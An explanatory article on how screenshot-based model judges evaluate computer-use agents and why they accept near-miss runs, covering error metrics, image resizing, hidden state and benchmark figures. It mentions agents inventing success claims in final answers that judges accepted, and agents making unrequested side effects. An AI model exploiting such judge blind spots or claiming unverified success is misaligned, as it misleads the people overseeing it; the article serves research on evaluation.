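# Why screenshot-based judges miss small errors by computer-use agents, and how hard test cases are built

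## How a screenshot judge works and how its errors are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Many researchers call it a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. To evaluate or train an agent, developers give it tasks and determine whether each attempt succeeded. They often leave that decision to a second model, called the judge. The judge is a vision-language model that reads the instruction and the screenshots of the attempt, then returns success or failure. Papers also call it a verifier, a critic or a reward model.

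Judges are known to sometimes accept an attempt that looks finished but contains one small error, such as a wrong digit in a form or a message to the wrong recipient. Whether a published accuracy figure reflects this weakness depends on which attempts the researchers tested the judge on and how they counted its mistakes.

### From instruction to verdict

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the Chrome browser and leave all other cookies alone. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, including one about Amazon's cookies in Chrome. In each task, the agent receives a screenshot of the desktop and responds with an action, such as a click at the pixel position (300, 540). A virtual machine carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent issues a special action, DONE,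 or runs out of steps. In the cookie task, a competent agent would open Chrome's settings, find the page that lists stored site data, search it for "amazon", delete the results and issue DONE.

The recorded sequence of screenshots and actions is the trajectory, or run. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, write it as

τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T, s_T+1),

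where each s is a screenshot, each a is the action that followed it, and the last s shows the screen after the final action. A judge J is then a function that takes the instruction I and the run and returns a single bit, 1 for success and 0 for failure:

J(I, τ) ∈ {0, 1}.

This is an outcome verdict, one answer about the whole run. A step-level verdict rates each action by whether it moved the task forward. The two can differ, so *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set from the Youtu-Agent Team, labels them separately and includes bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

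If the agent forgets to use the search box and deletes everything on the page, it removes Amazon's cookies but also all the others, which the user wanted to keep. Each step looks purposeful, and the run ends on an empty list, just as the correct run does. The two final screenshots differ only in whether the search box contains the word "amazon". A run like this, which is coherent and looks complete but violates one requirement of the instruction, is called a near miss. Xiong and colleagues describe another in the code editor VS Code, where the user wanted to change the line length and the agent entered 50 under a related but different option. A judge that only looks for the number 50 would miss the error.

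### What the judge receives

Few judges receive the whole of τ. Xiong and colleagues write the input as a selection τ′ ⊆ τ, and its contents vary widely between judges. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared six judging methods on smartphone tasks. In one mode of the benchmark A3, the judge receives only the last screenshot and a text list of the elements on it. SPA-Bench supplies every screenshot, with a red dot marking where the agent tapped. AndroidArena works mainly from a text log of actions and interface elements. Wang and colleagues' own simple judge takes the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run.

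Some judges also receive the agent's own words. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a judge from AgentRewardBench, a test set of web-agent runs. The prompt contains the goal, every action, the agent's reasoning for each action, and the screenshot of the last step. Other judges receive the agent's final answer to the user.

In the cookie example, these choices determine what evidence the judge has. The last screenshot shows an empty list, and a careful reader can also see the contents of the search box. The action log records whether the agent typed "amazon" before it clicked delete. A final answer such as "I have deleted Amazon's cookies" would read the same in both runs.

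Even a judge that receives every screenshot has no access to computer state that isn't shown on screen. *CUARewardBench* contains a run in which the agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes in the image editor GIMP. The screen never showed the file size, so the judge could not confirm the result.

### Why developers use judges

The main alternative is a state check, a program that inspects files, databases or application settings after the run. For the cookie task, Xie and colleagues' check retrieves Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and tests whether Amazon's entries are gone. A state check gives the same answer every time, but someone has to write it, task by task. OSWorld needed 134 different evaluation functions for its 369 tasks, and nine of its authors prepared the starting conditions and checking scripts. They occasionally needed reverse-engineering tools, for example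 to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird. Wang and colleagues say this per-task work is why mobile benchmarks have turned to model judges.

State checks also work poorly for tasks with many valid outcomes, because a script cannot list every acceptable result in advance. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct spreadsheet may list its records in different orders, and that a logo can satisfy a request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel.

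Human reviewers can decide such cases, but slowly. When Lù and colleagues prepared their test set, reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings against instructions, or 15 minutes each. That is practical for a test set that researchers build once, but hard to imagine for a training process that generates thousands of runs, each of which has to be judged.

### The WebVoyager evaluator and its successors

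*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent and an early judge that many later papers adopted. The researchers tested the agent on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that they could write down beforehand. For the rest, prices changed or several answers were acceptable.

They therefore gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, the instruction, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, and asked for a verdict of success or no success. Their prompt told GPT-4V to trust the screenshot if the answer contradicted it, but to "choose to believe the content" if the answer contained something that did not appear in any screenshot.

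He and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks. Agreement was 75.3% when GPT-4V saw only the last screenshot, 79.7% with two, 81.3% with three and 85.3% with the full run. GPT-4V's reported success rate also rose, from 47.7% with one screenshot to 58.3% with all of them, which suggests that when it saw too few screenshots, its errors were mostly rejections of successful runs.

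Later tests of the design gave worse results. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports relatively low agreement between this evaluator and human reviewers, and traces many of its false acceptances to claims that agents had invented in their final answers. Researchers still use the protocol, partly to compare new agents with old results. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the last 15 screenshots, using GPT-4o because GPT-4V is no longer supported. Some newer prompts reverse the rule on unsupported claims. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a claim that appears only in the agent's final message does not count.

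Newer judges also select which screenshots to use instead of taking those from the end of the run. WebJudge, proposed in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) first have a model write a rubric, a list of success criteria for the task, and then pick the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Lù and colleagues distinguish direct judges, which receive a fixed version of the run in one model call, from agentic judges, which have tools to open particular screenshots and actions, go back to them and search the record.

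### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, usually from people. By convention, "positive" means a successful run, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejects.

A hypothetical example shows how the usual measures work. An agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 60. Of the 40 failures, 30 are obvious (the application crashed, or the agent never got past a login page) and 10 are near misses. The judge does well on the successes and obvious failures but badly on the near misses.

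| Type of run | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Obvious failure | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Near miss | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All runs | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The table contains 57 true positives, 3 false negatives, 8 false positives and 32 true negatives. Most common measures are fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
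| Accuracy | Correct verdicts among all runs | (57 + 32) / 100 | 89% |
| Precision | True successes among accepted runs | 57 / 65 | 87.7% |
| Recall | Accepted runs among true successes | 57 / 60 | 95% |
| False negative rate | Rejected runs among true successes | 3 / 60 | 5% |
| False positive rate | Accepted runs among true failures | 8 / 40 | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures | (95% + 80%) / 2 | 87.5% |

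Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, needs one more step. It corrects the raw agreement between judge and people for the agreement they would reach by chance. In the example the judge accepts 65% of the runs and the people accept 60%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would accept a run 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of the time and both would reject it 0.35 × 0.40 = 14% of the time, so chance agreement is 53%. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement,

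κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.89 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.77.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance.

The judge accepts 8 of the 10 near misses, yet it looks serviceable by all of these measures. Its false positive rate is only 20% because the rate is an average over all 40 failures, and the judge accepts none of the 30 obvious ones.

The same judge could be tested on a different set of 100 runs, with 60 successes as before but with near misses for all 40 failures. If it accepts successes and near misses at the same rates as before, it accepts 57 successes and 32 near misses. Recall stays at 95%, but accuracy falls to 65%, precision to 64%, balanced accuracy to 57.5% and kappa to 0.17. The judge is no worse than before; these scores fall because the new set has no crashes for it to spot.

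Balanced accuracy and kappa do keep an uneven split between successes and failures from inflating a judge's score. A judge that accepted every run in the first set would have an accuracy of 60%, because 60 runs succeeded, but a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of zero. Neither measure helps when the failures in the test set are too easy to spot. For that, researchers have to report results on the near misses separately or build a test set out of them.

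Lù and colleagues did the latter, and their results show why the two kinds of error need separate figures. On the harder part of their test, two direct judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, 69.5% for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and 68.6% for GPT-5.5. Qwen accepted 95.2% of the successful runs but also 56.1% of the near misses. GPT-5.5 accepted only 19.3% of the near misses but rejected 43.6% of the successful runs. Filtering training data with one judge would therefore produce a very different collection than filtering with the other. These error rates are probably higher than on ordinary runs, since Lù and colleagues included an item in this part of the test only if three other models had often misjudged it.

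A judge's accuracy can stay almost the same while its errors shift from accepting failed runs to rejecting successful ones. Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager evaluator on 140 web runs that experts had labelled. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it accepted 45% of the failed runs and rejected 24% of the successful ones, for an accuracy of 67%. With the newer GPT-5.2, it accepted 10% of the failed runs and rejected 44% of the successful ones, for an accuracy of 70%.

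All these figures are measured against human labels, which are themselves uncertain. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators reviewing the same smartphone run agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time, while the best judge matched the final labels on 90.9% of the runs. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion before the judge was scored. Still, a difference of two or three points between good judges may come from the labelling as much as from the judges.

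People also overlook small errors. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to label a set of web runs, then showed them an automated judge's verdicts and reasoning and let them revise their labels. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed at first, though some annotators may have deferred to the judge. If the annotators did miss these failures, a test set that people labeled only once contains near misses marked as successes, and a judge that correctly marks them as failures will be scored as wrong.

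## The small errors that judges let through

A judge can miss a small error because of where the evidence is. The wrong detail may be in the last screenshot but only a few pixels wide. It may have appeared at an earlier step and then scrolled out of view. Or it may never have been on the screen, because it is in a file or a saved setting that the agent did not open.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive screenshot as the one that holds the evidence for a verdict. It divides judging into finding that screenshot and reading the detail in it. When the detail is small, the difficulty is mostly in reading it, and when it appeared long before the end of the run, the difficulty is in finding the screenshot. If the detail never appeared, there is no decisive screenshot.

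Published examples vary in strength as evidence. Some are recorded judge errors, while others are agent errors that a judge could plausibly miss.

### Visible but small

Many requirements depend on the state of one control, such as whether a box is ticked or a mode is on. Developers of judges know that these cues matter. Wang and colleagues tell their smartphone judge to look at selected tabs, checkboxes, highlighted items and confirmation messages. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents' answers rest on what was on their screens, requires its judge to list what it can see, including icons, badges, colours and selected states, before deciding whether the run succeeded.

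An agent can also change a control that the user never mentioned. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to create a folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B. That shortcut instead shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar, a thin strip that is easy to overlook.

Small cues can also lead a judge to reject correct work. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can open files and operate the application after the run has ended, and reports the judge's mistakes. In one run, the user wanted the media player VLC in full-screen mode. The agent did this, but the last screenshot still showed VLC's menu and progress controls, which can appear temporarily over a full-screen video. The judge, running on GPT-5.5, concluded that the video was still in a window and rejected the run. The benchmark's state check compared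 the size of VLC's window with the size of the screen and counted the run as a success. The judge had tools to make the same comparison but decided from the screenshots alone.

A wrong value may differ from the right one by a single character, such as a missing minus sign. In a spreadsheet task from the same test set, the user wants 29 old customer numbers copied into a new column and padded with zeros to seven digits, so that 3604 becomes 0003604. If an agent dropped one zero from one of the numbers, the sheet would look almost the same.

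Menus and settings pages place similar options side by side, so an agent can easily pick the option next to the right one. An agent in the study by Choi and colleagues clicked the thumbnail of a document's third page when it should have been working on the second. In the VS Code run mentioned earlier, the agent made a similar mistake when it put the number 50 under the wrong option.

Shi and colleagues report one such case. A user asked the agent to turn on Chrome's warnings about harmful or unsafe websites. Chrome offers standard and enhanced protection, and the run ended with standard protection on. Their judge read Chrome's preference files, opened the security page, found standard protection and accepted the run. The benchmark counts only enhanced protection as success, so this was a false positive. According to Shi and colleagues, the judge had access to all the evidence it needed but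 wrongly treated the two levels as equivalent.

The label is open to dispute, however, because the user asked for warnings and never mentioned enhanced protection. A human reviewer might have accepted the run too. In another of their cases, the check was looser than the instruction. The user asked for the Solarized Dark theme in the terminal, and the run ended with a dark theme in a different palette. The judge rejected the run, but the benchmark accepted any permanent dark theme and counted the rejection as an error. In both cases the judge read the setting correctly but disagreed with a check that does not quite match the instruction, so these cases are weak evidence about how well judges read screenshots.

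In other runs the content is right but its arrangement is wrong. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. Spreadsheet programs let long text run over into an empty neighbouring cell, so the two results can look very similar. They differ only in the spacing of the words and a thin grid line, which may disappear if the screenshot is shrunk before the judge receives it. A program that reads the workbook can look up which cell contains which text. The paper uses the example to illustrate what a screenshot judge can miss and does not report a particular judge's verdict on it.

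One of the agents that Choi and colleagues studied put a formula into the column "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned". The sheet contains a plausible formula in a plausible place, and a judge has to read the column heading to notice the error. They mention two similar mistakes, a formatting change applied to the wrong selection and an edit to a field inside a collapsed panel that is only partly visible.

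Finally, an action or an object may be slightly out of place. Another agent in that study chose the right menu item but clicked just beside it. In a presentation task from Shi and colleagues, the user wanted an image of 4 by 3 centimetres in the top-left corner of a slide. The agent inserted the right image at the right size, but at a vertical position of −1 centimetre. The judge scored the run 0.67, below the 0.8 needed for success, but the benchmark's check accepted it. The instruction gave no tolerance, so it is hard to say which verdict was right.

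A screenshot can also show more about geometry than the underlying file. Wei and colleagues point out that in the diagram editor Draw.io, a program can list the shapes, labels and connectors but may not be able to determine whether an arrow appears to join two particular boxes. They excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark because each had at least one requirement that needed a visual judgement.

### Visible only at an earlier step

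The second example from OpenComputer is a terminal workflow. The terminal had printed an error line, and the output file the task required did not exist. A screenshot captures only one scroll position, so if later output pushes the error line out of view, the final screenshot may show nothing unusual.

A judge that opened the screenshot from the right moment could still read the error line, but other evidence in this workflow is harder to see. Terminals do not normally display a command's exit code, the number that indicates whether the command succeeded. A screenshot also does not show that a file is missing unless the agent happened to list the folder. Wei and colleagues expect the same problem in developer tools and in the 3D program Blender, where success often depends on logs and intermediate files that do not fit on the screen together.

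Sometimes the last screenshot shows the result clearly, but the judge needs an earlier one to know whether it is correct. In one task from the test set of Shi and colleagues, a user had drafted an email to people who had not paid their tuition and wanted the agent to add the recipients from the payment record. At the end of the run, the recipient field contained four addresses. To verify them, a judge has to compare them with the payment record, which the agent presumably had open earlier. GPT-5.5, judging from only the first and last screenshots, gave the run 0.75, which was too low to count as success, although all four addresses were correct. A wrong address would have been just as hard to identify from those two images.

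Unrequested side effects can be hard to catch for the same reason. A person recording a 195-step run for the test set of Lù and colleagues published changelog content that the instruction had not asked for, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. A window that covers another can also hide the evidence for the rest of a run. But some early errors remain visible. In a 115-step recording from the same researchers, a pentagon drawn instead of a triangle still appeared in the exported image.

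### Absent from every screenshot

Some requirements concern things that never appear on the screen, like the file size of the GIMP image mentioned earlier. Shi and colleagues sorted the 321 runs in their test set by the evidence a judge needs to reach a correct verdict. In 192 runs, or 60%, the judge has to inspect a file, such as a document or an exported image. Another 89 depend on hidden state, such as application preferences or system settings. Only 40 can usually be decided from what is visible in the interface. The researchers wanted to emphasize hidden evidence, so tasks that can be judged from the screen are probably more common in ordinary computer use.

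One of the hidden requirements is that a change should last. A user asked for VLC's minimal interface, which removes the playback controls, and wanted the setting to survive a restart. The final screenshot showed the minimal interface, but a screenshot of the running program can't show how it will look after a restart. GPT-5.5, again judging from screenshots, also gave this run 0.75 and so rejected a run that had succeeded. VLC's configuration file contained the line "qt-minimal-view=1", so the setting would survive a restart.

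With another GIMP image, the judge with tools made the opposite error. The user had asked the agent to mirror a figure horizontally. The agent flipped the figure but did not save it, and the last screenshot still showed an open save dialog. The judge found the entry "Undo Flip Layer" in the interface, took it as proof of the flip and accepted the run, although the benchmark required a saved file. Here too, the instruction did not mention a requirement, in this case saving, but most people who ask for an edited image probably expect it to be saved.

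The screen can also be out of date. In the run for the customer-number task, a command-line update wrote the seven-digit numbers to the file, but the open spreadsheet did not refresh. The file was correct, but the judge scored the run zero because its screenshot showed the old view, and reading that screenshot more accurately would only have made the judge more confident in the wrong score.

When the evidence is missing, the verdict depends on what the judge assumes. Shi and colleagues tested four existing judges that work from screenshots alone. The most accurate, DistRL, accepted only 9 of 150 failed runs but rejected 59 of 171 successful ones. ZeroGUI accepted 28 of the failed runs and rejected 76 of the successful ones. Most of the errors were therefore false negatives. These totals suggest that a judge without evidence does not usually assume the agent succeeded, although they do not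 separate hidden errors from visible ones.

### How often agents make such errors

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models for small errors that a judge could miss. It measures how reliably they can put a single control into an exact state, such as a slider at a given value or a calendar on a given date. The benchmark has 2,209 items, of which 810 come from desktop software, 701 from websites and 698 from phones. It covers 23 types of control, from switches and checkboxes to colour pickers and table columns.

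Each item consists of one still screenshot and two instructions. In response to the first instruction, the model has to point to the control. In response to the second, it has to point to the place where an action would produce the requested state. With a volume slider, for example, the first point may fall anywhere on the slider, but the second has to fall in the small region that corresponds to the requested volume. Annotators drew boxes around these regions and recorded the states. The main score is

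exact-state rate = (1/N) Σ 1[p ∈ B and s = s_goal],

where N is the number of items, p is the model's second point, B is the annotated region for the target state, s is the resulting state and s_goal is the requested one. The bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise.

Ji and colleagues tested eight models. The table's second column gives the share of items in which the first point fell on the right control, and the other columns give the exact-state rate.

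| Model | Right control, average | Exact state, mobile | Exact state, web | Exact state, desktop | Exact state, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 19.6% | 32.8% | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 11.5% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| ShowUI-2B | 25.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
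| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Jedi-7B | 12.7% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

UGround-7B, an open model trained to locate interface elements, scored highest, with 32.8% on websites and an average of 22.8% across the three platforms. It found the right control about twice as often as it reached the exact state. The gap was especially wide for sliders and for seek bars, which move a video or song to a chosen position. It was much narrower for steppers, which change a number in fixed increments.

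In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues gave the model under test hints from a helper model, which described the target and drew a box around it. The hints raised the exact-state rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.9 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from the box. On websites, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its own helper, the model scored 11.8% without hints, 11.9% with the description alone, 24.7% with the box alone and 27.2% with both. It could evidently find many of the right regions as a separate task, but missed them when it had to choose its action directly. Even with both hints, it failed on nearly three quarters of the website items.

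These figures do not directly give a rate of near misses. The benchmark tests agents, not judges, and it allows a single attempt on a still image, whereas a real agent can look at the result and correct a mistake. Some failed clicks would also change nothing, which a judge might easily notice. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are better evidence of which controls cause trouble than of how often a current agent fails.

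For models from 2026 there are results on complete tasks. Wei and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 1,000 desktop tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each. It passed every check in 68.3% of the tasks and passed 88.4% of the checks in an average task. From these two numbers one can work out how far the failed runs got:

(88.4 − 68.3) / (100 − 68.3) ≈ 0.63.

The failed runs of GPT-5.4 thus passed about 63% of their checks on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 64.4% of the tasks and had an average score of 76.6%, the same calculation gives 34%. The two agents failed about equally often, but GPT-5.4's failures were much closer to complete. The average doesn't show how many of them missed only one check, but they would probably be harder for a judge to assess than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

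Agents also still make imprecise clicks. Choi and colleagues analysed the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from 2026. They found that the rate of errors in which the agent intended the right target but missed it was 27.5% on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small click targets. The rate of misreading the visible screen was 73.1% on OSWorld. One run can contain several kinds of error, and a model assigned the labels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

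A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement, so one mistake about a requirement can make a failed run look successful. On 120 runs that people had also reviewed, Wei and colleagues' model judge agreed with the reviewers on 92.2% of the individual requirements but on only 95 overall verdicts (79%).

### Which errors better eyesight could fix

Sharper vision or larger images should help most with details that are visible but small. A screenshot with enough resolution preserves the difference between one spreadsheet cell and two, or between six digits and seven. If an error was visible only at an earlier step, the judge has to find the right screenshot before better vision can help, and in a case like the tuition email it also has to compare two screenshots.

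A judge needs access to the computer, or to a record of its state, to learn an exit code that the terminal never printed, or to tell that the agent never saved an image or that a setting will be lost at the next restart. Better vision would not reveal these errors. It also would not have changed the verdicts on Chrome's protection level or VLC's full-screen mode, because in both runs the judge saw what was on the screen and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

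## How detail is lost within one screenshot

Before a vision-language model judges a screenshot, software resizes the image and divides it into small squares called patches. The model's vision encoder turns the patches into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then uses these tokens and the instruction to reach a verdict. A small detail can be lost at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

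### From the screen to the language model

Shrinking a screenshot permanently discards pixels. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out four vendors' resizing rules and checked them against the services' reported token counts. Claude models from version 4.7 onward shrink an image until its longer side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens. Earlier Claude models had limits of 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The two OpenAI models in the study keep the full image by default but reject very large ones, and Qwen3.8-27B shrinks only images that need more than 16,384 tokens. Google does not publish how many pixels a Gemini token covers, so Vohra and Xu estimate that Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps a longer side of 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at its default setting and about 1,300 at its lowest.

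Under these rules, all four vendors' current default settings leave a single 1920 by 1080 screenshot at full size. The older Claude limit would reduce its width to about 1,450 pixels, and the newer one would reduce the width and height of a 3840 by 2160 screenshot by a third each.

The limit can also depend on how a developer accesses the model. In *GUI-Lens*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a limit of 2,000 pixels on the longer side for Claude Opus 4.7 through the service they used. The open model Gemma-4-31B received only about 0.65 megapixels, less than a third of a 1920 by 1080 screen. Developers of judges may shrink screenshots further, since a run can contain dozens and each one uses tokens.

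After the image is resized, the encoder converts it into tokens, each a list of numbers that describes one square area. A token covers 28 by 28 pixels in the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 32 by 32 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. A control smaller than that shares its token with whatever surrounds it, so its state has only a small influence on the numbers. Even if the tokens preserve the detail, the language model may rely on other parts of the image, or on what such a screen usually contains.

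### A checkbox at three sizes

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a developer reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels. The width shrinks by a factor of 512/1920 ≈ 0.267 and the height by a factor of 332/1080 ≈ 0.307. A checkbox of 16 by 16 pixels then measures

16 × 0.267 ≈ 4.3 pixels across and 16 × 0.307 ≈ 4.9 pixels down,

or roughly 4 by 5. If the tick was a line two pixels thick, it is now about half a pixel thick and blends into the white around it. The box may look like the same grey smudge with or without a tick.

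To save more tokens, the developer could merge four screenshots into one image, in a two-by-two grid. If the merged image must also measure 512 by 332 pixels, each screenshot gets only 256 by 166.

| | 1920 by 1080 | 512 by 332 | Four screenshots in 512 by 332 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox, in pixels | 16 × 16 | 4.3 × 4.9 | 2.1 × 2.5 |
| Height of a 10-pixel capital letter | 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Tokens per screenshot | 2,691 | 228 | 57 |
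| Share of one patch that the checkbox fills | 33% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The last two rows assume patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Merging four screenshots loses no detail if the merged image measures 1024 by 664 and the service does not shrink it, because each screenshot keeps its 512 by 332 pixels. But the picture then contains four similar screens, and the model could attribute a detail to the wrong one.

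### Too few pixels or too few tokens

Vohra and Xu measured how small text can be before a model fails to read it. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey images and drew a red ring around each code so the models did not have to search for it. They defined the readable size as the capital-letter height at which a model reads half of the codes exactly. On images 1,024 pixels wide, the readable size was 6 pixels or less for all seven models. The capital letters in the 512 by 332 example would be 3.1 pixels tall, smaller than any in the test.

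The models needed larger letters on larger images, which the services shrink. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read letters of 4.2 pixels on the smallest image but needed 12.0 pixels on one 8,000 pixels wide. For Claude Haiku 5.5, resizing explains nearly all of the effect on that largest image. Claude's newer image-size limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, and the smallest readable letters were 1.73 times as large under the older limit. Resizing does not explain the results for Qwen3.8-27B. Its smallest readable letters grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller image sizes, which its service did not resize, so some detail must be lost after the resizing step.

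An earlier intervention study in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that an object's small size itself causes errors. But a small object has both few pixels and few tokens, and zooming in usually adds both.

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They collected questions about photographs that a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly when it also received a sharp crop of the relevant region. They then repeated the questions with weaker forms of help. One was a blurry enlargement of the region, made only from pixels the model had already received, which spans more tokens but contains no new information. The table shows the share of errors that each form of help corrected, with the share for the same operation on a random region of the same size in brackets.

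| Help given to the model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the region repeated | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
| Rest of the image masked | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| Region cropped at the same size | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| Region cropped and enlarged, no new pixels | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

In most of these cases, the model had received the pixels it needed, but they were encoded in too few tokens. The share of corrected errors that required new pixels was higher when the image had been shrunk more. It was 23% to 50%, depending on the benchmark, when the image kept a seventeenth of its pixels, and 12% to 23% when it kept a quarter. The 512 by 332 example keeps about a twelfth.

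The best enlargement depends on the content. For objects, accuracy kept improving until they were enlarged to between 6 and 12 times their original width and height. For text, the benefit levelled off by 4 times, and results got worse at larger sizes.

These experiments used photographs and fairly small open models, so the percentages may not carry over to screenshots or to the largest judges, but there is similar evidence from interfaces. In tests of eight models by Fu and colleagues, clicks hit targets covering less than half a patch only 7% of the time, and targets covering a whole patch or more about 60% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol missed a 23-by-23-pixel icon labelled "Chip planner" in all three attempts, but hit it every time when the researchers enlarged the screenshot by half.

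### Attention to the wrong region

Even when an image is sharp enough, a model can base its answer on the wrong part of it. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* found that models consistently attend to the right place even when they answer incorrectly, which suggests that reading a detail is usually harder than finding it. But Ge and colleagues found that masking everything outside the relevant region corrected 14 to 23 percentage points more errors than masking everything outside a random one. The region's pixels and tokens stayed the same, so the rest of the image must have interfered. Ge and colleagues always supplied the correct region, so their results do not show how often a model would have searched in the wrong place.

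Interfaces make the search harder because they contain many controls that look alike. To measure this, Zhang, Jing and colleagues built GUI-HalluBench, presented in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, with 1,000 cases that use English interfaces and 1,000 that use Chinese ones. In about 40% of the cases, the model has to locate an element that resembles another in looks or meaning, such as a tennis icon next to one for table tennis. In the other 60%, the model should report that the requested element does not exist, such as 17 November in a calendar that does not show that date.

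| Model | Located the right element among similar ones | Rejected a request for a missing element |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| SeeClick-9.6B | 38.3% | 25.1% |

The table gives the results on English interfaces for six of the 14 models. None of the 14 located more than about two thirds of the elements that had a similar neighbour. Not every miss was a confusion between neighbours, because a box in an empty part of the screen also counts as an error. GPT-4o was especially poor at placing boxes. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to list all elements on a screen, only 4.3% of its boxes on English interfaces matched a real one. A GPT-4o judge might still recognize an icon that it could not locate precisely.

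A judge can see two icons clearly and still not know which one does what, and a larger image does not fix this. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests whether models understand what parts of an interface do. On the same screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B found the right region 87.3% of the time when the question described its appearance, but 70.1% of the time when the question described its function. In multiple-choice questions about what would happen if the user interacted with an element, the wrong options that misled models most described the effects of other elements that looked similar.

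### Expectation in place of evidence

In the remaining 60% of GUI-HalluBench cases, the requested element does not exist, so any location a model returns is a hallucination. GPT-4o returned a location in 30.6% of the English cases, and SeeClick, a model trained to locate interface elements, did so in 74.9%. SeeClick's higher rate may be partly due to its training, if nearly every request it was trained on had a real target.

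Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to list everything on the screen before answering raised its rejection rate on English interfaces only from 67.8% to 68.5%. Further training, which included 10,000 interfaces with examples of both kinds of error, raised the rate to 74.3%.

The test asks for the coordinates of a bus ticket icon, which implies that there is one. The model might invent an icon less often if asked a neutral question about the same screen. But judges receive leading questions too, since a rubric item such as "the confirmation message appeared" may describe something that isn't there.

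Vohra and Xu studied how models answer when a detail has been lost. For codes much too small to read, the models mostly said they could not read them. For small objects in photographs, Claude and Gemini models said they could not tell in about half of the cases. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 43% to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

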